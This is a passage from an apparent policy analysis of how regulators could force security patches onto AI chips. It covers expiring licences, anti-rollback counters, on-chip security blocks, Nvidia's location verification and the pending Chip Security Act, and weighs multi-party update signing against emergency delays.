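| Spare fuses | Total running time with 6.8-day licences | Licence length needed to last five years |
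|---|---|---|
| 30 | 204 days | 61 days |
| 100 | About 680 days | 18 days |
| 300 | 5.6 years | 6 days |

Restarting a chip uses up its fuses faster, because the chip loses the rest of its current licence when it powers off. A chip that restarts once a week would use up 100 fuses in 700 days, even with longer licences.

A chip without suitable memory could instead send the regulator a request containing a random number at every start and wait for a signed reply. Each reply is valid for only one request, so the chip doesn't need to record old licences. But after a power cut, every chip in a data centre would be idle until its reply arrived.

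Intel already sells licences that unlock certain chip functions through Intel On Demand, an example cited in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). It shows that customers will tolerate signed licences, but a customer who breaks Intel's scheme gains only an extra feature, while one who breaks a regulator's licence could gain the use of a whole data centre.

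### Withholding licences from unpatched chips

An expiring licence makes an owner update only if renewal depends on which firmware the chip runs. The regulator can ask for an attestation of the firmware before each renewal and refuse chips without the patch. The attestation should also include the value of the anti-rollback counter, because otherwise an owner could install the patch, obtain the licence and go back to the old version.

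Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a *guarantee processor*, a separate processor that sits with an AI chip inside a tamper-protected enclosure and checks what the chip is doing. Each licence would state a minimum firmware version, and the guarantee processor would stop the chip if the firmware was older than that.

The two methods suit different data centres. Some operators keep their machines off the internet for security and would object to sending data out. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences through a *data diode*, a link that carries data in only one direction. This works when the minimum version is written into the licence, but an attestation has to leave the data centre, so somebody would have to carry it out by hand or provide a second link.

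In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose giving each firmware version a limited lifetime, perhaps one month for early releases and longer once the firmware is stable. If the owner hadn't installed a newer version before that lifetime ended, the device would lock.

#### How long an owner can keep the flaw

Suppose a flaw becomes public on day 0 and the patch arrives on day 52, the median delay for SGX fixes. Licences last 90 days, and from day 52 the regulator gives new ones only to chips that attest to patched firmware. An owner who wants to keep the flaw can renew on day 51 and use it until day 141. An owner who also has one unused licence can continue until day 231.

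In general, if the patch arrives on day P, each licence lasts L days and the owner has s licences in reserve, exposure ends by day

P − 1 + L × (1 + s).

| Licence length | Exposure ends, no reserve | Exposure ends, one licence in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Day 58 | Day 65 |
| 30 days | Day 81 | Day 111 |
| 90 days | Day 141 | Day 231 |

Shorter licences help a lot, but they can't remove the 51-day wait for a patch. The regulator could stop all renewals on day 0, but if renewal dates were spread evenly, about 58 percent of chips on 90-day licences would shut down before a patch existed. With 7-day licences, every chip would stop within a week and stay idle for about 45 days. This is a harsher form of the verifier's dilemma, because honest owners lose the use of the whole machine.

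*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* suggests limiting stockpiling by requiring owners to prove they have used their old licences before they receive more. Licences that answer a random number are also hard to stockpile, because each one works only for the chip's current request.

The dates in the table assume that the chip runs continuously. A meter that counts cycles limits how much work the chip can do, but it sets no calendar deadline, so an owner who stores an unused licence on day 51 could start it a year later. The delay may not matter much for a rule about the total computing that goes into a model, but it matters more if a state saves its cycles for a crisis. Petrie and Aarne recognise that owners might secretly leave chips idle to save up running time, and suggest usage reports as a remedy. A secure clock would set a calendar deadline, but it would also give the owner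 a reason to attack the clock.

Even an imperfect deadline is better than voluntary updates. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that delays installing a new rule on its own chips until its rivals have installed it on theirs, which leaves that state the only one still able to break the rule. If licences expire, this advantage can last only as long as the state's current licence and any others it holds in reserve.

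### When the break reaches the licence check

Expiring licences can force an update only if the flaw leaves the licence check intact. In a firmware-only design, the check is part of the same software as everything else. An attacker who can run code there may be able to stop the meter, disable the halt, or replace the regulator's public key with their own and sign new licences themselves. The regulator can then refuse to renew, but the chip will keep running the old firmware.

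| What the attacker controls | What happens if the regulator refuses to renew |
|---|---|
| A program that enforces one rule, such as a limit on how many chips work together | The chip stops when its allowance runs out |
| The attestation key of an old firmware version | The chip still stops, provided the regulator accepts only keys for the patched version |
| The firmware that checks licences | The chip keeps running |
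| The boot ROM, where the licence check runs later | The chip keeps running |
| The regulator's private key | The attacker can issue licences for any chip |

The most damaging class breaks are in the lower half of the table. A licence check in the firmware would have been useless against boot ROM breaks such as checkm8 and the attack on the Nintendo Switch.

An expiring licence can force an owner to patch a chip only if the part that enforces the expiry survives the break. Even an attacker who fully controls the vulnerable part must not be able to use it to change the enforcing part's code, its memory or the clock it counts. To stop the chip, the enforcing part must also control something the vulnerable part can't do without, such as the path by which data reaches the arithmetic circuits.

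If the flaw is in the part that enforces updates, the manufacturer can write a patch, but the owner can decline it, because only the flawed part could have made the owner install it. The enforcing part should therefore be so simple that it hardly ever needs a patch. It must also be separate from the part being updated and simpler than it.

At least part of the licence enforcement belongs on the same piece of silicon as the GPU, but out of reach of the GPU's ordinary firmware. One participant in the forum discussion pointed out that an external licence checker has to send the GPU a signal that it is clear to run. An attacker could record that signal and send it again, so the GPU would need something inside it that rejects repeated signals.

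A bare licence check is a good candidate for such a part because it only compares a few numbers, verifies a signature and counts down. O'Gara and colleagues recommend reducing the number of components that need defending and using formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that software behaves as specified. They doubt that anyone could prove this for every component under every condition, but a licence check might be small enough to verify this way.

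The guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne propose is much more ambitious. They would like it to be powerful enough to double-check the work of one of the 192 main computing units in Nvidia's Blackwell chip. It would also accept new rules as policy changed. A processor that does all this will probably need patches, so the licence check should be in a smaller part that the rest of the guarantee processor can't alter.

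In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) compares places to put the enforcement mechanism. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record operations and data transfers, and using them would be the cheapest option. But these counters were designed for debugging and firmware can access them, so they are the weakest choice against an adversary. An enclosed guarantee processor is easier to protect physically but is a single point of failure. Ansari suggests using the existing counters where operators cooperate and enclosed processors where the stakes are higher. This is sensible, although cooperative operators have the least need for a forced update.

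A chip's behaviour after its licence expires can create another vulnerability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would allow a severe slowdown instead of a shutdown. Petrie and Aarne consider an irrevocable minimal mode that runs the chip at reduced speed, to protect owners against excessive restrictions. They concede that nobody could patch a flaw in this mode without the owner's cooperation. A hostile owner could then let the licence lapse on purpose to reach the flawed mode.

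### Off-switches built into the circuitry

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, takes the separation much further. The proposal scatters thousands of small *security blocks* across the AI chip, each of which checks for a licence independently:

1. The block starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on.
2. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the authoriser.
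3. If the authoriser approves, it signs the number and returns the result as a licence.
4. The block checks the licence with a public key wired into the circuit and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing a small but essential job, such as routing data within the chip.

A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

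To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them. The blocks in the main design hold no secret keys, so an attacker would gain nothing by reading them out. Voltage glitching would also be much harder. The glitch attack on AMD's Epyc processors had to get past only one signature check, and the machine restarted after each failed attempt. An attacker glitching thousands of blocks one by one would lose all progress at each restart, because every allowance would return to zero.

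The main aim is to stop a secret project with about $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Spread over 10,000 chips, that budget is $100,000 per chip, five times the cost of the laboratory attack in the invented example. Petrie treats stopping an openly hostile state as a more ambitious goal. Nobody has yet tested the design on a real AI chip, so the per-device cost is unknown.

This strength also means that no update can repair the blocks. If somebody found a way to make their random number generators repeat old values, old licences would work again on every block of that design in every chip. The public key is also part of the circuit, so a thief who stole the matching private key, which authorises licences, could unlock the chips for as long as they lasted. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to approve each licence and using different keys for different batches of chips.

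Petrie's main protection against a design flaw is to use several different block designs. Some blocks could use a counter stored in fuses, with about 2,000 fuses covering daily licences for five years. Others could use different cryptography, or none at all. In the version without cryptography, the authoriser and the block share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must reveal the 50 that the block requests. An attacker who broke one kind of block would still have to get past the others. However, the shared-secret designs give attackers something to extract, and each added design means more circuits in which a mistake could permanently disable an honest owner's chip.

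The blocks also don't check the firmware version, so the authoriser has to ask for an attestation and refuse chips without the patch. A random number doesn't identify the chip that produced it, so an owner might attest with a patched chip and submit numbers from an unpatched one. An owner with 5,000 chips of each kind could leave the patched ones idle and run the rest. To prevent this, the chip's attestation would have to cover the random numbers too. A similar scheme in the forum discussion avoids the problem by giving each block its own key pair. The authoriser has to look up the matching private key, so it knows which block it is unlocking.

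| Where the licence check runs | What an attacker must defeat | Can a patch repair the check? | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chip firmware | One program | Yes, if the owner installs it | Perhaps within a year, on chips with suitable security features |
| Guarantee processor | One processor and its enclosure | Its changeable code, if the owner cooperates | Probably years if it is part of the chip, less if added to existing machines |
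| Embedded security blocks | Most of thousands of circuits | No | Years, as it needs a new chip |

The options in the last two rows depend on hardware that nobody has built into AI chips on a large scale. Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. A firmware licence is available sooner but fails against some of the breaks where a forced update matters most. Starting with firmware still makes sense, because the regulator can set up procedures for issuing licences and keep them when better hardware arrives.

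### What else an owner could lose

Like licence expiry, cutting an unpatched chip off from patched ones would make it less useful, because training a large AI model requires many chips that exchange data constantly. In Petrie and Aarne's proposed scheme, each guarantee processor encrypts the data it sends to other chips and gives the key only to approved ones. If approval required current firmware, unpatched chips couldn't decrypt data from patched ones.

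This puts pressure on an owner who has both patched and unpatched chips, or who plans to add new chips to an old cluster. It does little against an owner who leaves every chip unpatched, because those chips can still work together if the flawed firmware accepts their old approvals or if the attacker has disabled the approval check. The pressure should grow with each new generation of chips, much as new games gave PlayStation 3 owners a stronger reason to update. But better methods for training across loosely connected machines would weaken it, because a developer could use smaller groups of chips.

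Owners may also swap parts to escape a restriction. O'Gara and colleagues mention assembly lines that reportedly converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. They suggest *component pairing*, in which parts compare identifiers and do not work in a new combination. Pairing would make it harder to move memory or processors from a restricted board to an unrestricted one, but it would also make ordinary repairs harder.

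Services that check attestations can exclude unpatched machines without any new hardware. A company that rents out unpatched AI chips would lose any customers who insisted on patched ones, and an AI developer could refuse to send its model to a data centre that failed the check. But a laboratory that owns its chips and trains its own models has no such customers to lose, and the threat of exclusion would do almost nothing to make a state programme update.

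*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* suggests that a manufacturer could make the warranty conditional on updating. An owner who didn't update would lose out only if a chip failed, so blocking future purchases is a much stronger threat. Under the proposal, owners would have to update to keep a favourable status when applying to buy more chips under US export rules.

The value of that threat depends on how quickly chips become obsolete. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that a generation of chips stops being useful for the most advanced AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one appears. A company that wants to stay competitive can't skip its next purchase. But an owner may accept the loss if it needs only one long training run or can buy from a supplier outside the agreement.

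The rental model proposed in the forum discussion would give the manufacturer more power. Nvidia would give customers GPUs for free and sell them the right to run calculations on them. Customers would then be used to renewing a licence for commercial reasons, and a refusal would hurt them immediately. The drawback for Nvidia is that it would have to pay for the chips long before it earned the money back.

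Inspections can reach owners who want nothing from the manufacturer. An inspector who arrives unannounced can count the chips, collect attestations from them and look for signs of tampering. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish owners who will spend heavily on an attack but fear discovery from those who don't care whether anyone finds out. Inspections should work quite well as a deterrent for owners who fear discovery, especially if the chips are in sealed enclosures that show when they have been opened. Owners who don't care can refuse to let inspectors in, and then only a mechanism inside the chip or retaliation from outside has any effect.

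These methods work best on a large company with customers, a reputation and plans for its next data centre, and worst on a government that has already decided to leave the agreement. Only an expiring licence doesn't depend on what the owner wants later, provided the part that enforces it remains secure.

### Chips that never report

The owner of a smuggled chip has even less to lose by refusing an update. Inspectors cannot visit a building they don't know about, and the owner never expected a warranty. A command to switch off cannot reliably reach the chip either, since it may sit behind shielding with no internet connection. Petrie therefore uses a *dead man's switch*, which stops the chip when approval does not arrive.

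Under a system that relies on attestation alone, an owner can claim that missing chips were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie note that the chips may instead have gone to a secret data centre. With expiring licences, the regulator doesn't need to know whether the claim is true. It stops issuing licences for those chips, and they run only until their allowance and any stored licences are used up.

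Suppose, as another invented example, that 500 of the 10,000 governed chips are stolen on the day they start a 90-day licence, each with a second 90-day licence in storage. If the licence check works, each chip has at most 180 days of running time left. If the thieves have a break that disables the check, no patch will reach the chips, and the thieves can use all 500 until the hardware wears out.

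Smugglers may also try to keep obtaining licences. A chip in a secret data centre can truthfully attest that it has the latest firmware, and the attestation doesn't show where the chip is. Its owner could claim that it was still in a registered building and pass each new licence on to it. The regulator would need an inspection or a location check to discover this. The chip would at least be patched, so it would remain subject to whatever rules the firmware enforced.

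Chips sold before licensing existed are a larger problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that they will keep working for a substantial period, leaving a significant part of the world's computing power outside any licensing system. A firmware update could add licensing to some of them, but only if their owners install it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in controls would displace older ones in the most advanced AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on the new chips. Owners who object to licensing have a strong incentive to buy older chips while they are still on sale.

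## What today's AI chips support and who would control their updates

Nvidia already sells data-centre chips with several of the features that a forced update would need. The product brief for its H100, a Hopper-generation AI accelerator, describes secure boot, rollback protection and key revocation. A separate security device handles these and checks the GPU's firmware. In principle, such a device could keep enforcing a rule after somebody had broken the GPU's firmware, as an expiring licence would require. But a check at start-up can't make an owner install an update.

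### What Nvidia has published about rollback

Nvidia's HGX boards carry several GPUs for use in one server. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the firmware and driver versions that work with the company's protected computing modes. In a note on the page, Nvidia says it does not support downgrading from HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier for customers who use Secure AI.

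That wording could mean that the hardware blocks the old firmware, that the old firmware runs but fails attestation, or simply that Nvidia will not help customers who try it. Only a hardware block would stop a hostile owner. The note also concerns customers who use Secure AI, a mode that an owner trying to escape a restriction may not need.

Honest operators sometimes have good reason to choose a particular version. In one protected mode, firmware 1.6.0 has a known fault that can make a GPU lose its connection to the server during start-up, so Nvidia tells customers to use 1.7.0 instead.

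The same page lists the status of each firmware version's *reference integrity manifest* (RIM), a signed list of the measurements that genuine firmware should produce. A verifier compares this list with the chip's attestation. One possible status is CERTHOLD. In the usual standard for digital certificates, a hold is a suspension that the issuer can later lift or make permanent. If Nvidia uses the term in that sense, it can withdraw approval from a firmware version without changing anything on the chips, much as Intel does in a TCB recovery. A verifier set to ignore the hold would still accept the old version, as CyberLink's server did with outdated laptops.

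A regulator would need to know several things that the compatibility page leaves out:

- how many times the minimum version can rise before the chip runs out of steps
- whether the number is in the GPU's fuses, in the separate security device or in external flash
- whether Nvidia, the server maker or the owner can raise it, and whether the owner can block the change
- whether the chip's attestation includes the current minimum.

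Nvidia publishes most of this for its DRIVE vehicle chips, even the number of fuses, so it evidently doesn't consider such details too dangerous to disclose.

### Finding out where a chip is

Nvidia's newest tool for keeping track of chips after sale is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data centres. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a read-only, open-source program on the customer's servers collects data from the GPUs and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, and on the last two it also uses attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine.

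According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, Nvidia estimates a chip's location from communication delays with its own servers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the general method. A *landmark server* at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. If the reply arrives after t seconds and signals travel at speed v, the distance d between them can be at most

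d ≤ v × t / 2.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply after 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 25 milliseconds. A quick reply shows that the chip is nearby because the owner can't speed the reply up. A slow reply is inconclusive, since the owner or a busy network may have delayed it.

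The method works only if the proof of identity can be trusted. An owner who has extracted a chip's attestation key can copy it to an ordinary computer in Malaysia and ship the chip to China. The computer will answer quickly and correctly every time. TEE.fail demonstrated a similar attack, in which the attacker presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from another machine as their own. After a break like that, nobody can rely on location reports until the chips have new keys.

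Companies joined Fleet Intelligence voluntarily at first. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that gives them preferred access to scarce chips. Even then, Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia went further. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that the company will require the service at non-US "neoclouds", firms that rent out computing power on Nvidia chips. These firms will use it to show US export officials what hardware they have and where it is. Nvidia hadn't said when the requirement takes effect, which chip generations it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes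 with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia will inspect customers' sites after delivery.

The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small part of the market. By May, the US Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers alone, although none had shipped by then, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

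Fleet Intelligence can't stop a chip, and Nvidia said when introducing it that it contained no kill switch, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025). A smuggler can also leave the program off the server. Nvidia can treat missing data as a warning and refuse to sell the customer anything more. It stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under investigation for suspected smuggling, after some of Nvidia's inspections were blocked, as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A sales ban doesn't affect GPUs that a customer already has.

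### What the Chip Security Act would require

Congress is considering whether to require some form of location check. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted, according to Transformer. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had never knowingly helped.

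The main bill on this subject is the Chip Security Act, which Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, sponsor in the House of Representatives. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that the House leaders of both parties wanted chip restrictions in the final bill and that revised wording was still circulating. Two days later, Congress had not passed the Act.

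Press accounts often describe location tracking as compulsory. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported in March that the bill "mandates location verification", and Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) refers to location trackers on some chips. These descriptions fit the original bill, Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which would have made the Commerce Department require location verification on the chips themselves within 180 days.

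The newer wording is looser. In June, Huizenga (2026) offered the Act as an addition to the House defence bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. This text requires a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether an exported chip has ended up in a forbidden country. Signals to a landmark server would qualify, as would regular inspections of the data centre or regular statements by a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for. The text would therefore require checks for diversion but not electronic tracking. Commerce could still insist on tracking in places where it expects smuggling, because the text allows different mechanisms for different regions and companies. Congress may change the wording again.

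| Deadline after enactment | What the Commerce Department must or may do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Propose rules |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and start requiring a mechanism on exported chips |
| 2 years, then yearly for three years | Assess stronger mechanisms and ways to prevent tampering |
| Up to 2 years after an assessment | Require stronger mechanisms, if it considers them appropriate |

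The later assessments must estimate the cost of defeating the stronger mechanisms "at scale", which is close to the per-device cost. This is a sensible requirement, but the estimate isn't due until a year after the first mechanisms become compulsory, so Commerce might choose the first mechanisms without knowing how cheaply an owner could break them.

The June text also says little about recovery. After allowing reasonable time for repairs, Commerce may require a report when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is where it should be or when there are signs of tampering. The text itself doesn't oblige an owner to install a patch. The text applies when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it doesn't seem to cover a chip that was already abroad and stays with its owner.

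The text also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, *geofencing* (which makes a chip stop working outside a permitted area), or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. These clauses limit what Congress would order, but they don't clearly forbid Commerce from going further, and another clause preserves the department's existing enforcement powers.

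The industry disputes that even location checks are practical. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports the Semiconductor Industry Association's objection that the requirements are new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply, though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not comment. Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account easier to believe, at least for recent chips whose owners cooperate.

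### Foster's plan for unlicensed chips

In May 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* said that Foster wanted to go beyond location reporting and have chips refuse to start without the proper export licence. It called this much harder than finding a chip's location. The Chip Security Act doesn't include this requirement. According to Infobae, Foster now plans a separate bill for 2027 that would require operators to have a licence for advanced processors and each processor to verify its licence before connecting.

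Foster's bill would have to define "connecting". If a chip checks its licence only before joining an outside network, an owner could still train a model in an isolated data centre. If the chip instead checks before it starts computing, the plan resembles offline licensing. The bill would also have to settle whether licences expire. A permanent licence would keep working after the chip moves to another country, and it would give the owner no reason to install a patch.

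| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Direct effect on a chip in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | Nvidia will require it at neoclouds outside the US, with no known start date | None |
| Chip Security Act, June text | Pending | None, but the people responsible may face penalties |
| Foster's next bill | Not yet introduced | The chip would refuse to start or connect |

### The argument over kill switches

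Nvidia argues that a kill switch built into a chip would be a permanent flaw. This objection is strong against fixed circuits such as Petrie's security blocks. It is weaker against a switch in firmware because Nvidia could patch it, though a hostile owner could also break it more easily than a fixed circuit.

Compulsory licences also make chips depend on an outside licensing service. If an attack or a failure takes that service down, every chip stops when its current licence expires. With 7-day licences and no reserves, a week's outage would shut down all governed chips, including those that hospitals and banks rely on. Longer licences would reduce this risk but prolong exposure to known flaws.

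Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that a location check doesn't give anyone remote control of a chip. TRT World reports that security specialists think such checks can work without endangering the chip or the customer's data. Both claims seem right for a program that only reads information and answers signals.

Reporting and control are harder to keep apart after a class break. Once attackers can forge the reports, the manufacturer has to replace the broken firmware or keys. Cooperative owners will install the replacement, but if the regulator also needs reliable reports from hostile owners, it needs some way to force the update on them, and the supporters' assurance no longer holds.

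A forced update also gives its sender more power than a kill switch does. A kill switch can only stop the chip, whereas new firmware could slow it down, copy the data it processes or quietly corrupt its results. Nvidia's customers already trust the company with this power whenever they install its firmware. But for now they can test an update on a few machines first, wait to see whether others have trouble, or stay on the version they have.

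### Why a buyer might distrust the update channel

China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia over whether location features could serve as back doors into secure systems, which Nvidia denies. Beijing has also repeatedly accused US lawmakers of using the chip bills to turn trade and technology into weapons. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the same complaint in July.

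Part of this is ordinary diplomacy, since China has an interest in opposing export controls. But a Chinese buyer could worry about forced updates even without believing that today's chips have a back door. Nvidia has to follow US law, and US rules can change after the sale, so a buyer who accepted forced updates would have to accept restrictions that hadn't been written yet. In November 2026 alone, according to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese developers' access to rented chips abroad and put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, which limits their access to US technology.

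Any government that depends on American chips could share China's concern, including a US ally in a trade dispute. One reader commenting on the 2025 Tom's Hardware report objected that no sensible country would give a foreign government that much control over critical infrastructure.

Publishing the source code of the Fleet Intelligence program lets customers check what the program collects, but not what the firmware underneath does or what the next version will do.

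A worried buyer may disconnect the chips from the internet and refuse all updates, which leaves known flaws in place. The buyer may also switch to chips from another country. The June text allows for this risk by letting Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burden US competitiveness and enough foreign chips are available without such requirements.

### Sharing control over updates

Petrie and Aarne's proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (*flexHEG*) are meant to make such chips acceptable to governments that don't trust each other. Three of their safeguards affect updates: several parties have to sign each update, the code is public, and owners have a say in what their chips enforce. Each safeguard makes abuse harder but also gives someone a way to delay or block a patch.

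#### Several signers

Suppose that n parties hold signing keys and a chip accepts an update only with k signatures. A thief then has to steal k keys to install malicious firmware, and

n − k + 1

parties can block a patch by refusing to sign. The table shows the effect with five signers. It assumes that they need 1, 3, 5, 9 and 20 days respectively to examine an urgent patch.

| Signatures required | Keys a thief needs | Refusals that block a patch | Days until the patch is signed |
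|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 20 |

Suppose two of the signers belong to one bloc of countries, two to a rival bloc, and one is neutral. If an update needs three signatures, either bloc can push one through by persuading the neutral signer, and the other bloc would probably not accept chips on those terms. If it needs four, every update requires support from both blocs, so neither can use an update to sabotage the other, but each can block any patch on its own.

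No choice of k avoids this, because the chip can't distinguish a useful patch from a harmful one. Any bloc that can veto a harmful patch can also veto a useful one, and may want to. Aarne and Petrie worry about a state that delays new rules on its own chips. A state that was secretly exploiting a flaw could similarly delay the patch by asking for another round of checks, which would seem like a responsible request.

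#### Public code

Public source code lets outsiders look for hidden restrictions and back doors. The signers also need to know that the file they are signing comes from that code. They can check with a *reproducible build*, in which each signer compiles the code independently and should get an identical file. Setting this up takes some engineering, but it needn't add much delay once it works.

The public review itself is a bigger problem in an emergency. Attackers could read the fix in the source code before any chip had installed it, without having to compare old and new firmware. A two-week review would give them at least two weeks' head start.

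The signers could instead let a small group of inspectors from each country examine an urgent patch in secret, and publish the code later. Secrecy would protect chips during the review, but everybody else would have to trust the inspectors. If the inspectors missed a back door, someone might find it after publication, but by then the firmware would be running on most of the chips.

#### The owner's consent

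A right to refuse updates protects an owner against new restrictions. But if the right also covers security patches, a hostile owner will use it to leave the flaw unpatched, and the regulator will again have to rely on owners to update voluntarily.

A compromise would require consent for new rules but not for repairs to existing ones. Somebody would then have to decide whether each update is a new rule or a repair. Suppose a rule allows an owner to link at most 1,000 chips, and a flaw has let the owner link 5,000. The regulator would call the patch a repair. The owner would lose a working cluster and might well call it a new restriction. A government could also present a tighter limit as a bug fix.

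Advance notice protects owners less than requiring their consent does. It gives them time to test the update, find problems and object in public, but they can't refuse it for ever.

#### What the safeguards cost in an emergency

In the earlier example, a patch arrived on day 52 after a flaw became public, and an owner with one 7-day licence could keep using the flaw until day 58. Suppose that the regulator must now allow 14 days for public review, wait another 9 days for four signatures, and then give owners 30 days' notice. The patch takes effect 53 days later, on day 105. If the regulator renews licences as usual until then, the owner can keep the flaw until

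105 − 1 + 7 = day 111.

With 90-day licences, exposure ends on day 194 rather than day 141. The signers could save 9 days by examining the patch during the public review, but the notice period causes most of the delay.

| Safeguard | Abuse it makes harder | How a hostile party could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Several signers | One government or key thief changing all the chips | Refuse to sign, or keep asking for more checks |
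| Public code | Hidden restrictions and back doors | Study the correction and attack unpatched chips |
| Owner's notice or consent | Sudden or unwanted restrictions | Keep using the flaw until the deadline, or refuse the patch |

A faster emergency procedure could let two signers issue a temporary patch that lapses after 60 days unless the full group approves it. Because nobody can reset a burned fuse, the temporary patch could not advance the anti-rollback counter, so the owner could reinstall the flawed version during those 60 days. The regulator could refuse licences to chips that had been rolled back, as long as the licence check itself was still secure.

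It may be safer to let the emergency signers only suspend the old firmware, not install code. Chips running the suspended firmware would receive no new licences until the full group approved a patch. Estonia similarly suspended its faulty identity cards before revoking any. Nobody could use this power to read an owner's data or tamper with results. But honest owners would lose the use of their chips while the signers deliberated, and a government that controlled both emergency signers could shut down its rivals' data centres by declaring their firmware unsafe.
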